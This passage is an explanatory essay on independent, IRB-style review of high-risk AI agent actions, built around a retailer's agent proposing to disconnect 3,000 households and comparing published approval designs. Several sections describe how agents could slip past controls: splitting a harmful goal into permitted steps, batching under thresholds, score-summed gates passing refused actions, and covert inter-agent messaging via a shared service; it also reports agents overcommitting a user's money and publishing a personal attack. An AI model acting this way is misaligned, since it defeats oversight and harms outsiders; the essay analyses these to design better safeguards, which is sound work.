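# Independent Ethics Review of High-Risk Actions by AI Agents

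## What ethics review is, and what it would mean for an AI agent's actions

In an ethics review, people who will not carry out a planned activity decide before it starts whether its risks to others are acceptable. The best-known form is the research ethics board, a committee whose approval is required before a study on people can begin. This committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in Britain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, the field's central problem is when it is permissible to expose some people to risks of harm for the benefit of others.

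AI agents raise the same problem outside research. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as sending messages, moving money or running code, rather than only answering questions. Some of these actions are hard to undo and affect people who never agreed to them. One proposed safeguard is independent review, in which a reviewer decides whether an action should go ahead. The reviewer gains nothing from the action going ahead and does not answer to whoever the agent works for.

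### A retailer, its agent and 3,000 households

Suppose an energy retailer uses an agent to manage overdue accounts. The agent picks out 3,000 households in arrears and proposes to disconnect them remotely through their smart meters. A manager at the retailer reads the proposal and approves it.

The technology for this is ordinary. British suppliers can switch off a smart meter remotely, though only under strict conditions, according to Smart Energy GB's *Smart meter and disconnection*. Retailers in New South Wales have had the power since October 2020, according to *Remote de-energisation and re-energisation* (2025), from the state's energy and water ombudsman (EWON). EWON's *Energy disconnections cause serious harm* (2026) reports that 9,998 homes in the state lost their supply for non-payment in the second half of 2025. The agent's single proposal covers an unusually large number of households,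 equal to nearly a third of that total.

The retailer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that lawyers count three parties where computer scientists have usually modelled two, leaving out the third party with whom the agent does business. Some AI developers do account for third parties. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), distinguishes principals, whose instructions carry weight and for whom the model acts, from third parties, whose interests it should consider. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. An agent that followed this guidance might well flag that a disconnection would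 hurt somebody, but it would still be working for the retailer.

The households are outsiders, meaning people whom an agent's action affects but who are not the agent's principal. The term is broader than the legal term "third party" because it includes the account holder, who has a contract with the retailer, as well as the children in the house and the tenant who moves in next month, who have none.

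The manager's approval shows that the retailer wants the disconnections and takes responsibility for them. It cannot show that the households accept the danger, because the retailer has no standing to accept it for them. Supply terms usually give the retailer a contractual right to disconnect customers for unpaid bills. But only one person in each house signed those terms, perhaps years ago, and a general right to cut off debtors is a poor substitute for agreement to lose power on a particular night with a medical device plugged in. Riedl and Desai note that a principal cannot authorise what the law forbids, but some of the 3,000 disconnections could be reckless even if all of them are lawful.

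The retailer may also fail to foresee the harm a disconnection will cause. EWON lists failing medical devices, fear of spoiled medication and children sent to stay with relatives among the harms that customers reported, and calls them foreseeable and avoidable. EWON works from complaints, so its list shows that such harms occur but not how common they are. They are foreseeable in the aggregate, but a manager can know that some of 3,000 homes contain a device that keeps someone alive without knowing which ones. In 2007 a woman in Auckland who used a home oxygen machine died less than three hours after her retailer cut off her electricity over an unpaid balance.

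Remote switching also removes an unintended safeguard. EWON explains that where a technician still has to attend, the visit and the notice left at the door often prompt people in difficulty to ask for help before they lose power. Remote disconnection can also harm people who had no part in the original decision. In November 2024, a woman moved into a home that another retailer had disconnected remotely. Her own retailer lacked the approved safety plan it needed to reconnect her, and the other retailer raised the wrong service order. She got power on 18 November, a week after she had signed up.

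Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. The book offers two familiar remedies: liability, which makes the actor pay afterwards, and regulation, which constrains the action beforehand. Energy law already uses liability. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Annual compliance and enforcement report 2025–26* (2026) records that the retailer EnergyAustralia paid $142,800 over alleged breaches of consent and disconnection rules. Such a penalty may make retailers more careful, but it doesn't help a household while its power is off. The case for acting beforehand is stronger with agents because they can repeat an error many times. In the book's example, a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, but an agent that misreads it keeps placing bad orders until somebody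 notices. If a retailer's list of medical exemptions is out of date, an agent relying on it will repeat the error for every home the list should have protected.

### How a research ethics board works

American boards work under the Common Rule, which covers research on people when a federal department conducts, supports or regulates it. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the procedure.

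The researcher submits a protocol, the written plan of the study, together with the consent form that participants will read. The board, which has at least five members including one from outside the institution, normally considers the protocol at a meeting with a majority of members present. Approval requires votes from a majority of the members present. Low-risk studies can go through a shorter process. No covered study may start until it is approved.

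The board must first decide whether the researcher has minimised the risks by using sound procedures that do not expose people to danger unnecessarily. It must then decide whether the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. A study with large benefits can still fail the first test if a safer design would answer the same question. In the retailer's case, a reviewer would first ask whether the retailer could recover the debts in a way that endangers fewer people, and only then whether the money justifies the remaining danger.

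The board can approve the study, refuse it, or require changes before approving it. It must give its reasons for a refusal in writing, and the researcher may respond. Requiring changes may be the most useful of these powers for agents, because many bad proposals are close to an acceptable one. A board could tell the retailer to take out every home with registered medical equipment, or to send someone to knock on the door first. It could also ask the retailer to reduce the supply instead of cutting it off. RMIT's *Banning energy disconnections shouldn’t destabilise markets, study finds* says this is possible in France and Spain and keeps essential household services running.

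The board continues to oversee a study after approving it. Researchers must report proposed changes and wait for the board's agreement before making them, unless a participant faces an immediate hazard. They must also promptly report unanticipated problems that involve risks to participants or others. Most studies that went before the full board return to it for review at least once a year, and the board may send an observer. The board can suspend or terminate its approval if researchers depart from its requirements or unexpected serious harm occurs. That power was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, in June 2026, under *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*.

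A reviewer can suspend only work that is still unfinished. A trial recruits patients over months, so if a patient dies in the second month, suspending the trial can protect those who would have joined in the third. When a single command disconnects 3,000 meters, there is nothing left to suspend. For the power to suspend to be useful, a reviewer would have to require the retailer to disconnect homes in small groups and check what happened to each group before starting the next.

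Under the Common Rule, university officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not. In the retailer example, executives could cancel the disconnections after a favourable review but could not go ahead with them after a refusal, because the reviewer would then only be giving advice.

### Consent and acceptable risk

The Common Rule lists informed consent as a criterion for approval, separate from its two criteria on risk, and the board must find that a study meets all the criteria. Participants' consent is therefore not enough to get a dangerous study approved. For example, the board would have to reject a trial of a slightly better cold remedy that was likely to kill a third of the volunteers, however freely and knowingly they had agreed. Boards apply this limit on consent even though philosophers disagree about the reason for it.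 Some point to the role that participants play in research, and others to the public's trust in medicine.

The Common Rule also allows a board to waive or alter consent under certain conditions, but in an ordinary review it has no matching waiver for the judgement on risk. Research ethics thus already has a procedure for people who have not been asked for consent, in which a disinterested group weighs the danger on their behalf. The households are in roughly that position. Asking 3,000 debtors to consent to disconnection would be pointless, since nearly all would refuse, and a rule that made their refusal decisive would abolish disconnection. A reviewer can still judge whether the retailer may impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it.

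By the same reasoning, the manager's approval would count for little even if it were a kind of consent. Agreeing to a risk to oneself does not alone make the risk acceptable, and the manager is agreeing to a risk to other people.

### Where the analogy strains

The Common Rule covers systematic investigations that aim at generalizable knowledge, so it does not apply to the retailer's debt collection. Anyone who wants a review board for AI agents has to argue by analogy with research, and the analogy is weak in some places.

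The obvious difficulty is speed. A board reads a plan over weeks, while an agent can act within seconds of forming one. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a University of Oxford workshop where researchers and committee members worried that the existing system might not respond fast enough even to changes in a study's AI methods, which happen much more slowly. They suggested rapid review and periodic re-examination. Delay would do little harm in the retailer's case, because the debts are months old and can wait another fortnight. The difficulty is worse for an agent that has to respond to a cyberattack or a failing machine, because waiting itself puts outsiders at risk.

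Part of the gap closes if the reviewer examines a plan that covers many actions, as research boards do when one approval covers every patient in a trial. Similarly, to disconnect customers remotely in New South Wales, a retailer needs a safety plan and a customer procedures plan that the state's consumer agency has approved, covering risk assessments, scripts for talking to customers and ways to complain. EWON has still seen a growing number of complaints, several of them about consequences of the plan requirement itself, such as new occupants whose preferred retailer has no approved plan. Approving a plan also assumes that whoever carries it out will follow it. A researcher who changes the procedure goes back to the board, but an agent may work out each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so within hours its actions may no longer match the approved plan.

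Another difficulty is that the board's approval criteria concern risks to subjects, the people whom the researcher studies, while "others" appear mainly in the duty to report unexpected problems. Researchers have usually met their subjects, informed them and asked for their consent. An agent's actions mostly endanger outsiders, whom nobody has informed and whom the principal may be unable to list. The board would then have to protect these outsiders through its judgement of risk alone, without the consent that also helps protect research subjects.

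The benefits also differ. Kerasidou and colleagues describe committees as balancing risks to participants against benefits to future generations and society, along with the interests of researchers. The main benefit of the disconnections is revenue for the retailer. They may also benefit other customers, if unpaid bills push up everyone else's prices, but the retailer would have to demonstrate this. A reviewer who applied the research formula unchanged would be substituting a company's income for a gain in public knowledge, and it is far from obvious that the same level of risk should be accepted in return.

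Under the Common Rule, a board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as their influence on public policy. This exclusion is sensible, since a board could otherwise block sound research because it disliked the politics of the result. The board should still consider any harm that the study itself does to participants, however late it appears.

With an agent, there is often no such break between the act and its later effects. A home that stays disconnected for more than six months needs an electrical safety certificate before the power can return, which is a delayed effect of the original command. If the first 3,000 disconnections bring in money, the retailer will probably repeat them and its competitors may do the same. A reviewer who ignored these effects would miss much of the harm, but one who considered everything would soon be deciding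 whether any household should lose power over a debt, which is a matter of energy policy. EWON is pressing for changes to the national rules on this, including raising the minimum debt for disconnection from $500 to $1,000. A workable limit might be to count the effects of the proposed action and of its likely repetition by the same principal, while leaving the law on disconnection to legislators, though the Common Rule offers no ready wording for such a limit.

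### Approval prompts and model testing

Two existing safeguards look like independent review. One is the approval prompt, a message in which an agent asks its own user to allow an action. It resembles review in timing, because the action waits for an answer. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn that constant requests lead to habituation, fatigue and superficial consent, and they would reserve prompts for actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or likely to affect people other than the user. Better prompts would help the retailer's manager by showing the affected accounts and not just a total, but the decision would still belong to the party that profits if the action goes ahead. Shi and DiFranzo also observe that the person who gives permission may not be the person who later needs a remedy.

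The two researchers also examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Of these, 30 clearly showed effects on third parties, 4 clearly showed a checker separate from the part of the system that acts, and 1 clearly showed a way for someone to challenge an action. That last document was about design in general, not a running agent. One person did most of the coding, and companies may have controls they do not publish, so the figures cannot show how many working agents lack such protections. They suggest that people who build and describe agents often recognise effects on outsiders without providing any procedure to protect them.

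Testing a model before release resembles independent review in another way, since the testers may have no connection with the eventual user. A 2021 Peaceful Science article proposed boards modelled on IRBs that would approve new AI products before companies deployed them. Such a board would judge the product once, for all its uses. Shi and DiFranzo explain that this misses deployment mistakes, because a model can do well on a benchmark while the company that deploys it gives it too much access or places the human check after the irreversible step. The relevant facts may also not exist yet when the model is tested. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, argues that whether a consequential action is right often depends on current facts, such as whether a licence is still valid, which are held in outside records that the agent's own software does not consult. The retailer's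 agent could have passed every test of reasoning and honesty and still send the command to a home where someone began using an oxygen machine last week. To prevent that, a reviewer needs the list of homes and the residents' current medical records before the command goes out.

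## Published designs for independent approval of agent actions

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers and business writers proposed committees that would review the plan of an AI project before work began, much as a research ethics board reviews a protocol. Several papers from 2026 are closer to what the retailer's case needs, because they describe software that holds back a single action until it meets certain conditions.

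### Committees for AI projects

Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, complained that many people had called for an AI review board but few had said how to build one. Jordan compared the IRBs, animal care committees, and biosafety committees that already vet American research. Biosafety committees review work with recombinant DNA, which scientists assemble from different sources. Jordan thought they were the best model for AI because they deal with the most uncertain science and sort projects by danger before deciding how closely to look at them.

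Jordan proposed four risk groups for AI, like the four that biosafety rules use for organisms and toxins. Group 1 systems, such as a game that adjusts to its player, pose no threat to anyone's welfare or ability to make decisions. Group 4 systems could do irreparable damage for which countermeasures are a distant prospect. Researchers would only have to notify a local committee of group 1 work, but they would need its approval for group 2 work. The most dangerous projects would also go to a federal committee, as would the deployment of any system without a reliable off switch. Each local committee would have at least seven human members, two more than the minimum for an IRB, including at least one from outside the institution.

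These groups classify systems, which suits research better than it suits the retailer. An agent that manages overdue accounts is an ordinary product, and its danger depends on which homes are on each night's list. The federal tier was also less secure than it looked, because Jordan took the idea from a National Institutes of Health committee that the institutes had turned into a forum with a broader remit in April 2019. The original committee held public hearings on the most worrying DNA projects. Jordan acknowledged other hazards, including capture by powerful interests, packed membership, and boards with too little money or authority to investigate.

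In April 2021 Reid Blackman argued for company review boards in a Harvard Business Review article, *If Your Company Uses AI, It Needs an Institutional Review Board*. *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*, a summary from the engineering association IEEE, describes a board of engineers, lawyers, ethicists and subject experts, with at least one member from outside the company. The board would ideally see a project before development starts. To stay consistent, it would compare each case with its earlier decisions, as medical boards do, and use invented cases where it had no precedent.

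A medical board's refusal is final, but IEEE lets each company choose how much authority to give its board and whether to allow appeals. It advises companies that a board with more authority will probably reduce more risk. At the retailer, the executives who want the debts paid would decide whether the board's refusal could stop them. Jonas Schuett and colleagues later designed such company boards in more detail.

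Some organisations have set up boards of this general kind. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating algorithm review boards for organizational responsible artificial intelligence governance*, interviewed 17 technical staff and found that organisations used algorithm review boards in finance and, extensively, in health care, alongside other controls. The sample is too small to establish how often the boards stop anything.

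### Stanford's condition on grant money

Voluntary review reaches only the people who choose to use it. To address this, Stanford University's AI institute agreed not to release a grant until the researchers had completed review by a separate panel. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, say they set up the panel because IRBs, including Stanford's, treated most AI research as work on algorithms and so outside their remit.

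Applicants attached a statement of the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a strategy for reducing each risk and a design decision that put the strategy into practice. The institute first chose, on merit, the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two academics then read each one, one from the proposal's broad field and one with a different perspective, and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals and asked some teams to respond before sending the institute its recommendation.

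The institute kept the final decision. Researchers could not skip the review, but the panel could not veto a project.

One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse the sensors and promised to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team's reply covered data protection but not what would happen once somebody sold the technology. The team also committed to explaining the privacy features in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. The safeguard is modest because an employer could misuse the sensors without reading the papers.

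In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all 6 large projects and 10 of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. Panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned on 26 of the 35 small projects.

In a survey that drew answers from 23 of the small projects, all respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their design. The effect appeared smaller in interviews, where 4 of 16 researchers could name a concrete part of the project that they had changed, though one of the four was reconsidering the main research question. Another researcher might have changed how the team collected data but had already collected it, which is a good argument for early review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes beforehand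 and that a few people had applied because of the review. The panel never recommended against a project in the first year, so there is also no evidence of how the institute would have treated a refusal.

Stanford University (2023) reported that other Stanford programmes were exploring the scheme and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants, and the panel's organisers wrote to the National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Bias had come up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The letter describes the panel's work as coaching, though the panel tells the funder when it thinks a project's benefits do not outweigh its risks. The review was still running this year. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* asks for a one-page ethics statement and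 lists the panel's recommendations as one of seven selection criteria.

Stanford's review had force because the institute withheld grant money that the researchers needed. The retailer's agent needs credentials to send commands to the meters, and these could be withheld in the same way.

### Signed evidence for each action

Salfeld-Nebgen proposes letting the agent plan freely but withholding the power to carry out actions that its organisation has designated as high-risk. A separate program, the governance hub, holds that power and releases it in four steps.

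1. The agent declares the action it intends to take. The hub gives this request a random identifier and returns a list of the evidence it requires.
2. The agent collects a statement from each of several independent sources. Each source checks one condition and signs its answer with a cryptographic key that the agent does not have. The signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the statements. The hub verifies them and applies a fixed policy, so the same facts always produce the same decision. Unless the policy permits the action, the hub refuses it.
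4. If the policy permits the action, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that reveals later tampering.

In the paper's main example, an agent has finished a new software feature and wants to release it to the live system. It needs signed statements from the automated test system, the code review system and a security scanner. The test system might report that the software passed and that the tests covered 94.2% of the code. The hub checks each signature against a key it already holds and rejects the request if any statement is missing or has expired. It also confirms that each statement carries the identifier for this request, so the agent cannot reuse a clean scan from an earlier one. It then applies the policy, which requires passing tests with at least 80% coverage, approval from at least two reviewers,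 no unresolved review comments, and no vulnerabilities of high or critical severity found by the scanner.

For the retailer, the hub could require a statement about each home from the register of medical equipment, signed within the past hour. That would protect a resident who began using an oxygen machine last week, provided somebody had registered it. The hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true, so a statement based on an error in the register would still have a valid signature. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges this, and also that a fact can change between the check and the action. A short expiry time reduces the risk of such a change but doesn't eliminate it.

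The organisation also decides which actions count as high-risk and what the policy requires. So although the evidence would come from independent sources, the retailer could write a policy that requires only that a debt be more than 60 days old, and the hub would enforce it.

### Harmful goals split into harmless steps

Salfeld-Nebgen also admits that an agent can get around even a well-written policy by breaking a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, since the hub will allow every one. Human institutions have a similar problem when a doctor writes a formally correct prescription for an improper purpose.

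Suppose a landlord asks an agent to get rid of a tenant with a protected lease. The agent books noisy repairs, withdraws the tenant's parking space and sends a lawful notice of inspection every week. The contractor's licence is valid, the parking agreement allows withdrawal and each notice gives the required warning. Every source signs a true statement and every request satisfies the policy, but together the actions drive the tenant out after three months.

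The evasion can happen without anyone intending it. If the retailer's policy requires a stricter check for any batch of 500 or more disconnections, an agent told to finish today may find that batches of 499 avoid that check, and seven such batches would cover all 3,000 homes.

A running total would catch the batches. The landlord's agent is harder to stop because its steps differ in kind, so there is no obvious total to track. The hub can make one action depend on another. In a second example, it does not let an agent prescribe for a transferred patient until the hub has a signed receipt showing the release of the patient's records. Blocking the landlord's agent would instead take a rule that refuses a step because of earlier ones, and whoever wrote the rule would have to foresee the combination. The log would at least contain the whole sequence. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests adding human review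 for novel or unusual patterns, and a person who read three months of entries about one tenant might well question their purpose.

A research ethics board has an advantage here because a study's protocol states its purpose as well as its procedures. A reviewer of agents could likewise ask for a plan with a stated goal and check later steps against it. An agent or principal could still get approval by lying about the goal, but the lie would be on record.

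### Execution grants

In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a design that checks the final action against a stated intent. They focus on what can change between approval and execution. For example, a manager may approve one list of homes on Monday, and the agent may act on a refreshed list on Tuesday. In their design, a decision applies only to one final action with every detail filled in, and any relevant change requires a new decision.

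The decision can be written as a function:

Γ(K, P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

Here x is the exact action and I is the trusted record of the agent's assigned goal. K and P are two policies, Ev is the evidence, Ctx is the context and t is the time. The outputs are the decision d, a reason code r and a derivation π, which a separate program can check. Each policy can require evidence, and every required item must be found valid. An item that is unknown, missing, expired or contradictory counts against the action. After a favourable decision, the system can issue an execution grant, a single-use permission that an operator can revoke before it is used.

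The operational policy P can add requirements to the root policy K but cannot remove or weaken any, and this relationship matters most for independent review. If a regulator wrote the root policy, the retailer could run its own system and set stricter rules but could not drop the check for medical equipment. This would protect outsiders in a way that Salfeld-Nebgen's hub does not when the principal writes the whole policy.

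Wu and colleagues built a small version of the design for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived together, and exactly one succeeded. The test shows that the single-use rule can work in software. The design does not establish that the evidence is true, that the recorded intent matches what a person wanted, or that the agent has no other way to produce the same effect, such as a spare password that lets it act without a grant.

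### Combining several gates

An action may need more than one kind of approval, and how a system combines them can undo the protection. In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) studies three automatic checks, or gates: whether the agent has permission, whether the organisation can afford the action, and whether the data behind it are valid. These gates apply fixed rules, unlike the AI reviewers sold with coding agents.

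If the gates' scores are added up, an action can pass despite a refusal whenever the other gates' maximum scores total at least the threshold. Suppose each of the three gates gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a refusal. With a threshold of 2.5, a single refusal stops the action, because the other two gates can add up to only 2. With a threshold of 2, the action can go ahead even if one gate refuses. Besanson tested 264 settings of weights and thresholds. In the worst setting, adding the scores let through 48 of the 98 combinations in which at least one gate had refused.

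The alternative is to block the action if it fails any gate. This is much safer for outsiders because, under a total score, recovering enough debt could make up for a failed check on household safety.

A gate that corrects an action instead of refusing it can create another problem. Suppose an agent orders 1,000 parts at a mistaken price of $1 each, under a spending limit of $5,000. The permission gate approves the $1,000 order. The data gate then corrects the price to $10, and the agent places a $10,000 order that the permission gate never checked. Running every gate again on the corrected action fixes this. When two gates can both make corrections, their order can also affect the result, as it did in 86 of the 243 cases in a computer check.

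A reviewer of agents who required changes, as research ethics boards often do, would face the same problem. If the reviewer removes every home with medical equipment from the retailer's list and the agent adds new homes to recover the same amount of money, somebody has to check the new homes.

None of Besanson's gates checks for harm to outsiders, except perhaps the affordability gate, which includes a limit on carbon emissions. Besanson deliberately introduced two kinds of fault that no gate covered, and the combined system missed them. A check on household safety would therefore need its own gate. The study simulated decisions without using an AI model, so it shows how these failures happen but not how often they happen in companies.

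### Designs that take account of other parties

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a design for agent testing in which several supervisors, who may be people or AI systems, examine a proposed action before it runs. One checks whether the action stays within the agent's permissions, and another judges its wider consequences, including how it could affect other agents or systems. For example, an agent might use a permitted tool to upload a message to a shared package service, allowing agents that are supposed to work separately to communicate. The supervisors can form their views separately before comparing them, and the system then allows the action, blocks it or pauses it for a person to review. This is close to independent review of a single action, but it is designed for testing agents, and its example concerns effects on other agents rather than on members of the public.

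For agents that do business with other companies, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves human review to the organisation that deploys the agent. That organisation decides which actions are serious enough to pause for review, such as a bid above a certain value. The framework also recommends a clearance period before a transaction becomes final, so that the principals have time to intervene. Such a delay would help with the retailer's single command to 3,000 meters, but the households would benefit only if somebody acting for them could use it to intervene.

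*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) approaches the problem through tort law, which decides who must compensate whom for harm. Its "Reasonable Agent" standard requires an agent to describe an action and get confirmation before taking it if the action is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. A developer whose system lacks this check may be liable for the result. Users can relax the requirement by knowingly choosing an autonomous mode, but a blanket setting such as "send replies autonomously" does not cover false and damaging claims about someone else.

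The user gives the confirmation, which works well when the user is the one at risk. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. He would surely have refused if it had asked him. In another case, an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and its operator had not read the post. A confirmation prompt might have stopped the post, but only if the operator cared about the maintainer. Liability still gives developers a reason to install a check, which the purely technical designs do not.

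*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes giving institutions a veto over AI and draws on IRBs for the procedure. One weakness it lists is that IRBs have no authority over harm to people outside a study. IRBs approve studies in advance, and the paper's equivalent is a review before licensing, which would happen long before an agent drew up any list of homes.

### How the designs compare

A design would need to meet five conditions to be a full counterpart to a research ethics board. Its reviewer would have to rule on the particular action or batch, be independent of the principal, judge harm to outsiders, decide before the action happens, and have the power to stop it.

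| Design | Who decides, and on what | Independent of the principal? | Judges harm to outsiders? | Binding? | Before the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Research committee, plus a federal one for the riskiest projects | Partly; the local committee needs one outside member | Yes | Yes | Before the project |
| Blackman's company board, as described by IEEE | Company board, on products and projects | Mostly not; one outside member | Yes, as ethical risk | The company chooses | Before development, ideally |
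| Bernstein and colleagues | Academic panel, on grant proposals | Of the research team, but not of the university | Yes | Review is compulsory; its advice is not binding | Before the grant |
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Fixed policy, on each action | The evidence is; the policy is the organisation's | Only if the policy covers it | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Two fixed policies, on each action | Only if an outsider writes the root policy | Only if a policy covers it | Yes, if no other route exists | Yes |
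| Besanson | Three automatic gates, on each action | No | No, apart from a carbon limit | Yes | Yes |
| *Safe AI Evaluation* | Human or AI supervisors, on each action in a test | Separate from the agent, but part of the evaluation | Effects on other agents and systems | Yes | Yes |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | The deploying organisation's staff, on serious actions | No | Only if the organisation chooses to | Yes | Yes, with a delay before completion |
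| Yao | The user, on each high-risk action | No | It triggers the prompt; the user judges it | Yes | Yes |
| *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* | Institutions with a veto, on AI systems | Intended to be | Treated as a gap in IRBs | Yes | Before licensing |

None of these designs meets all five conditions, and no other published design was known to do so as of December 2026, though a company may run such a review without publishing it. Some committees consider society at large, but they review projects or systems rather than single actions. The designs that can stop a single action mostly check permissions and facts, or leave the judgement to the principal's side.

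Salfeld-Nebgen's software example already relies on human judgement, since the policy requires two approvals from code reviewers. The retailer's system could similarly require an independent board's approval, in the form of a signed statement that applied to one list of homes and expired after a day. The retailer would have little reason to install such a system voluntarily, so somebody would have to require it. In New South Wales, the obvious candidate is the consumer agency that already approves retailers' safety plans, because it could reject any plan that didn't include such a system.

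## Which actions should go to review, and at what level

An independent board cannot review everything an agent does. In one evening, the retailer's agent might look up thousands of accounts, draft hundreds of letters and propose one mass disconnection. Only the disconnection needs a committee's review. Research regulators, who face a milder form of this problem, sort studies into levels of review so that a taste test of a new cereal does not have to wait for a committee meeting as a drug trial does.

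### Exempt, expedited and full-board studies

Exempt studies need no ordinary board review. The Common Rule's exemptions, as HHS sets them out, cover taste tests of wholesome food, research on normal classroom teaching, and surveys whose answers could not harm respondents if leaked. They also cover brief, harmless experiments, such as asking adults to play an online game or split a little cash with someone else. A few exempt studies still need a limited check, mainly on privacy.

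An activity can lose its exemption when it involves more vulnerable people. A survey that is exempt for adults may not be exempt for children, and no exemption covers a study aimed at prisoners.

Exempt projects can still harm people. One exempt category covers federal projects that study public benefit programmes, including changes to how much people receive, provided that the agency lists the project publicly before it starts. A cut in benefits could hurt a family far more than a survey would. A similar list for agents would be dangerous if it exempted whole kinds of activity. If "debt collection" were on the list, the retailer's agent could disconnect 3,000 homes without review.

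The next level is expedited review, in which the board's chair or one or more experienced members decide without a meeting. A new study normally qualifies only if it is of a kind on a federal list and involves no more than minimal risk. An advisory committee stressed in a 2013 draft for HHS that being on the list does not by itself make a study minimal risk. Minor changes to studies the board has already approved can also receive expedited review. Other non-exempt studies go to the full board.

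Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition does not specify whose daily life counts. Disconnecting the electricity is plainly more than a minimal risk for a home with an oxygen machine. For other homes in arrears, a retailer might argue that the risk is minimal because power cuts are an ordinary nuisance for most households. That is doubtful, because an ordinary power cut ends without the household having to find money for the bill.

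The definition also covers only the danger to each person, not the number of people who face it. Suppose an action gives everyone it affects a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which a reviewer counts as minimal risk. The chance that anybody dies is about 0.3% if the action affects 3,000 people, but if it affects ten million, about ten people will die. Few studies enrol that many people, but an agent can send one command to every customer of a national company.

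### A reviewer who can approve but not refuse

An expedited reviewer has all the board's powers, including approving a study or requiring changes, except that only the full board may refuse a study. The Commerce Department's version of the Common Rule still contained this limit in July 2026, in the eCFR section *Expedited review procedures for certain kinds of research*.

The limit protects researchers from one person's veto, but it doesn't prevent the reviewer from approving a study that should have been stopped, although the board must keep its other members informed of what the reviewer approves. Regulators can accept this imbalance because expedited studies are supposed to carry little risk, so a mistaken approval should do little harm.

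The arrangement would suit an AI reviewer, a separate AI model that checks an agent's proposed action before it runs. The AI reviewer could approve an ordinary action in seconds and pass a doubtful one to people. The action would wait for their decision, so outsiders would remain safe and a mistaken objection would only delay the principal. But a human reviewer may lean towards approving, because approval finishes the case while raising a doubt makes work for somebody else. The full board should therefore check a sample of approvals as well as hear the cases reviewers pass up to it.

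### Sorting an agent's actions

Software designers already sort agents' actions, mostly to decide when to interrupt the user. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The developer first labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button may be, and scrolling down a page never is. The system asks the user about every "always" action and runs every "never" action automatically. An AI judge then decides whether each "maybe" action needs the user's approval.

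The judge is useful because the same type of action can have very different effects. A click may open a menu or buy a plane ticket. The judge doesn't check actions labeled "never", but an action that is easy to undo can still do harm before anybody undoes it. If the retailer's agent wrongly removed a home from the register of medical equipment, a clerk could restore the entry in a minute, but the home might lose power first.

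Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, consider impact as well as reversibility. Their "approval gate" first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. Adding the forbidden list to the levels of research review would help, since a board should not have to meet to reject an action that is never acceptable.

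Official guidance mostly agrees on what should trigger human attention. Singapore's government framework for agents recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and at any limits the user has set. In Australia, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and reserving human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, novel, directed outside the organisation or proposed with low confidence.

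The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of November 2026 by the European Commission's science and ethics advisers, applies a similar test to whole deployments. It accepts that lower-risk uses may move faster, but recommends stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. It also calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. These recommendations would help decide which agents need a review system at all, but a deployment that is usually low-risk can still become dangerous when it receives an unusual list of homes.

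For independent review of single actions, four features seem to matter most:

- Severity is the worst harm that the action could plausibly do to one outsider.
- Reversibility is whether anyone could undo that harm. The retailer can switch the power back on, but this does not help someone who died while it was off.
- The number of outsiders covers the problem of many small risks.
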